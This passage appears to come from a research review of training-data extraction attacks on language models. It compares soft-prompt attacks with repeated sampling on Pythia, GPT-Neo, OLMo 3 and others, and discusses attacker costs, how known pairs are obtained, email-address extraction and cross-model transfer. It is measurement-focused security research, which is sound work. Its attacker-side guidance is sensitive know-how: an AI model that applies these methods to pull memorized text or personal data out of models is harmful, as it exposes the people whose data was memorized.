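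| Pythia 6.9B | 56.1% | 6.4 | 8.7 | 14.1 |

On the Pythia models, a fixed soft prompt beat 20 ordinary samples by at most 2.5 points. An attacker who can sample repeatedly gets most of the soft prompt's benefit without training anything.

The generated prompt's gain over plain prompting shrinks as models grow, mainly because plain prompting misses fewer suffixes on larger models. On every model in the table, the generated prompt recovered between 29% and 36% of the suffixes that plain prompting had missed. The generator may have memorized some of these suffixes from its own training pairs.

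Model size has a larger effect than tuning. Al Sahili and colleagues recovered 70.6% of the suffixes from GPT-J 6B with 20 samples and no soft prompt, more than any attack in the first table recovered from GPT-Neo 1.3B with the same 50-token prefixes.

Ranking the answers by confidence is an exception. Yu and colleagues' best untuned combination on GPT-Neo 2.7B ranked about 441 correct answers before the 100th error, while Ethicist ranked 538 on a model half that size. The larger model's probabilities did not make up for having no trained prompt and a weaker confidence score.

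### Cost, known pairs and access

Ozdayi and colleagues' prompt took about seven GPU-hours to train (0.9 hours on eight GPUs), after which each prefix needs only one continuation. Al-Kaswan and colleagues drew 100 candidates for each of 1,000 prefixes in about an hour on one consumer GPU. If the GPUs were equally fast, training a prompt would save GPU time only after roughly 7,000 prefixes, so sampling uses less of it for a few hundred targets.

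Beam search uses more memory as beams are added. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it used 8.8 gigabytes with one beam, 12.0 with two and 20.7 with five. Going from two beams to five recovered only seven more suffixes per 1,000.

For many attackers, finding the known pairs is probably harder than paying for the computation. The attacks in the first table used more than ten thousand passages that the organisers had already checked for memorization. An attacker with the weights could do the same check on public web text by giving the model long prefixes and keeping the passages it completes. None of the four teams appears to have measured how the gain changes with fewer or unfiltered pairs.

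When known pairs are scarce, an attacker would want one prompt to work with many kinds of request. Nakka and colleagues trained soft prompts to extract email addresses from GPT-J using one question format, then tested them with others. Prompts trained on one of the four formats recovered 5.0%, 6.2% and 6.0% of the addresses with the other three, about the same as prompts trained on those formats (3.8%, 5.7% and 6.1%). Prompts trained on the other three formats transferred less well. The test covered 308 people, so one percentage point is about three people, and the results are at most weak evidence that soft prompts transfer between formats.

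The weights of a commercial model are secret, so an attacker can only sample outputs and rank them. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, this method extracts about 51% of the suffixes, compared with 63% to 65% for the best attacks that use the weights.

### Moving a prompt to another model

An attacker could get around this limit by training a soft prompt on an open model and using it on a closed one, but the evidence is discouraging. A soft prompt that Yang and colleagues trained on GPT-Neo 1.3B lowered extraction from GPT-Neo 2.7B by more than 20 points, whether they stretched its vectors or replaced them with the nearest real tokens.

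*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) found the same on a different task, recalling facts. Soft prompts transferred extremely poorly between models with vectors of the same size, except between a model and a smaller copy distilled from it, probably because the copy's embeddings were initialized from the original's. With a soft prompt, BERT, an older Google model, answered 48.26% of the questions correctly. Replacing each vector in the prompt with its nearest word reduced this to 1.21%.

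They also report that vectors that start as real words are always still nearest to those words after training. This supports the earlier guess about why Yang and colleagues' rounded prompt was the first 100 tokens of the vocabulary.

By contrast, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts on Qwen3-VL-8B, an image-and-text model, and inserted them unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B. On 18 of 20 object-detection datasets, the soft prompts worked better than a written instruction distilled from them, by an average of 2.3 points on the standard accuracy score.

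So a soft prompt can carry over between two versions of one model family, at least when it describes a task. Transfer is harder for memorized text, because each model has memorized different passages. Even a soft prompt that transferred perfectly would not work on a closed service, which accepts only typed text.

### Newer models and unselected text

No published study appears to have tested extraction with a shared soft prompt on a general-purpose model larger than Pythia 6.9B, or on one released since 2023. The available figures for newer models are from plain prompting and are far lower than those on the challenge passages.

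*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gave several open models 50-token prefixes from their own training data and counted how often they wrote the next 50 tokens exactly. OLMo 3 did so in 1.28% of its outputs, and at least once in ten tries for 1.8% of the prefixes. For Comma, which was trained on openly licensed text, the figures were 2.15% and 3.1%. When OLMo 3 completed a prefix correctly at least once, it did so in about seven of the ten tries on average, so repeated sampling found few additional passages.

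Repetition probably explains much of the gap from GPT-Neo's 45%. Comma reproduced 0.9% of the sequences that occurred once in its training data and 48.5% of those that occurred at least ten times, although the second group had only 26 prompts. OLMo 3 reproduced only 2.8% of its most repeated sequences, so repetition does not have the same effect on every model.

Cooper and colleagues recovered only 7.5% of 10-token Wikipedia suffixes from the larger OLMo 2 32B with greedy decoding, and they attributed about a quarter of that to guessing, based on a control on unseen text. At rates this low, a gain of one or two percentage points from an optimized attack would mean little without the same control.

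The closest test of soft prompts on unselected text is Wang and colleagues' experiment with StarCoderBase and code. A fixed soft prompt raised the extraction rate by 10% to 15% of its original value, and a generated one raised it by 21% to 32%. If the same proportions held for OLMo 3, its rate would rise from 1.28% to between 1.4% and 1.7%. This is a rough guess, since soft prompts may affect extraction of code and web text differently.
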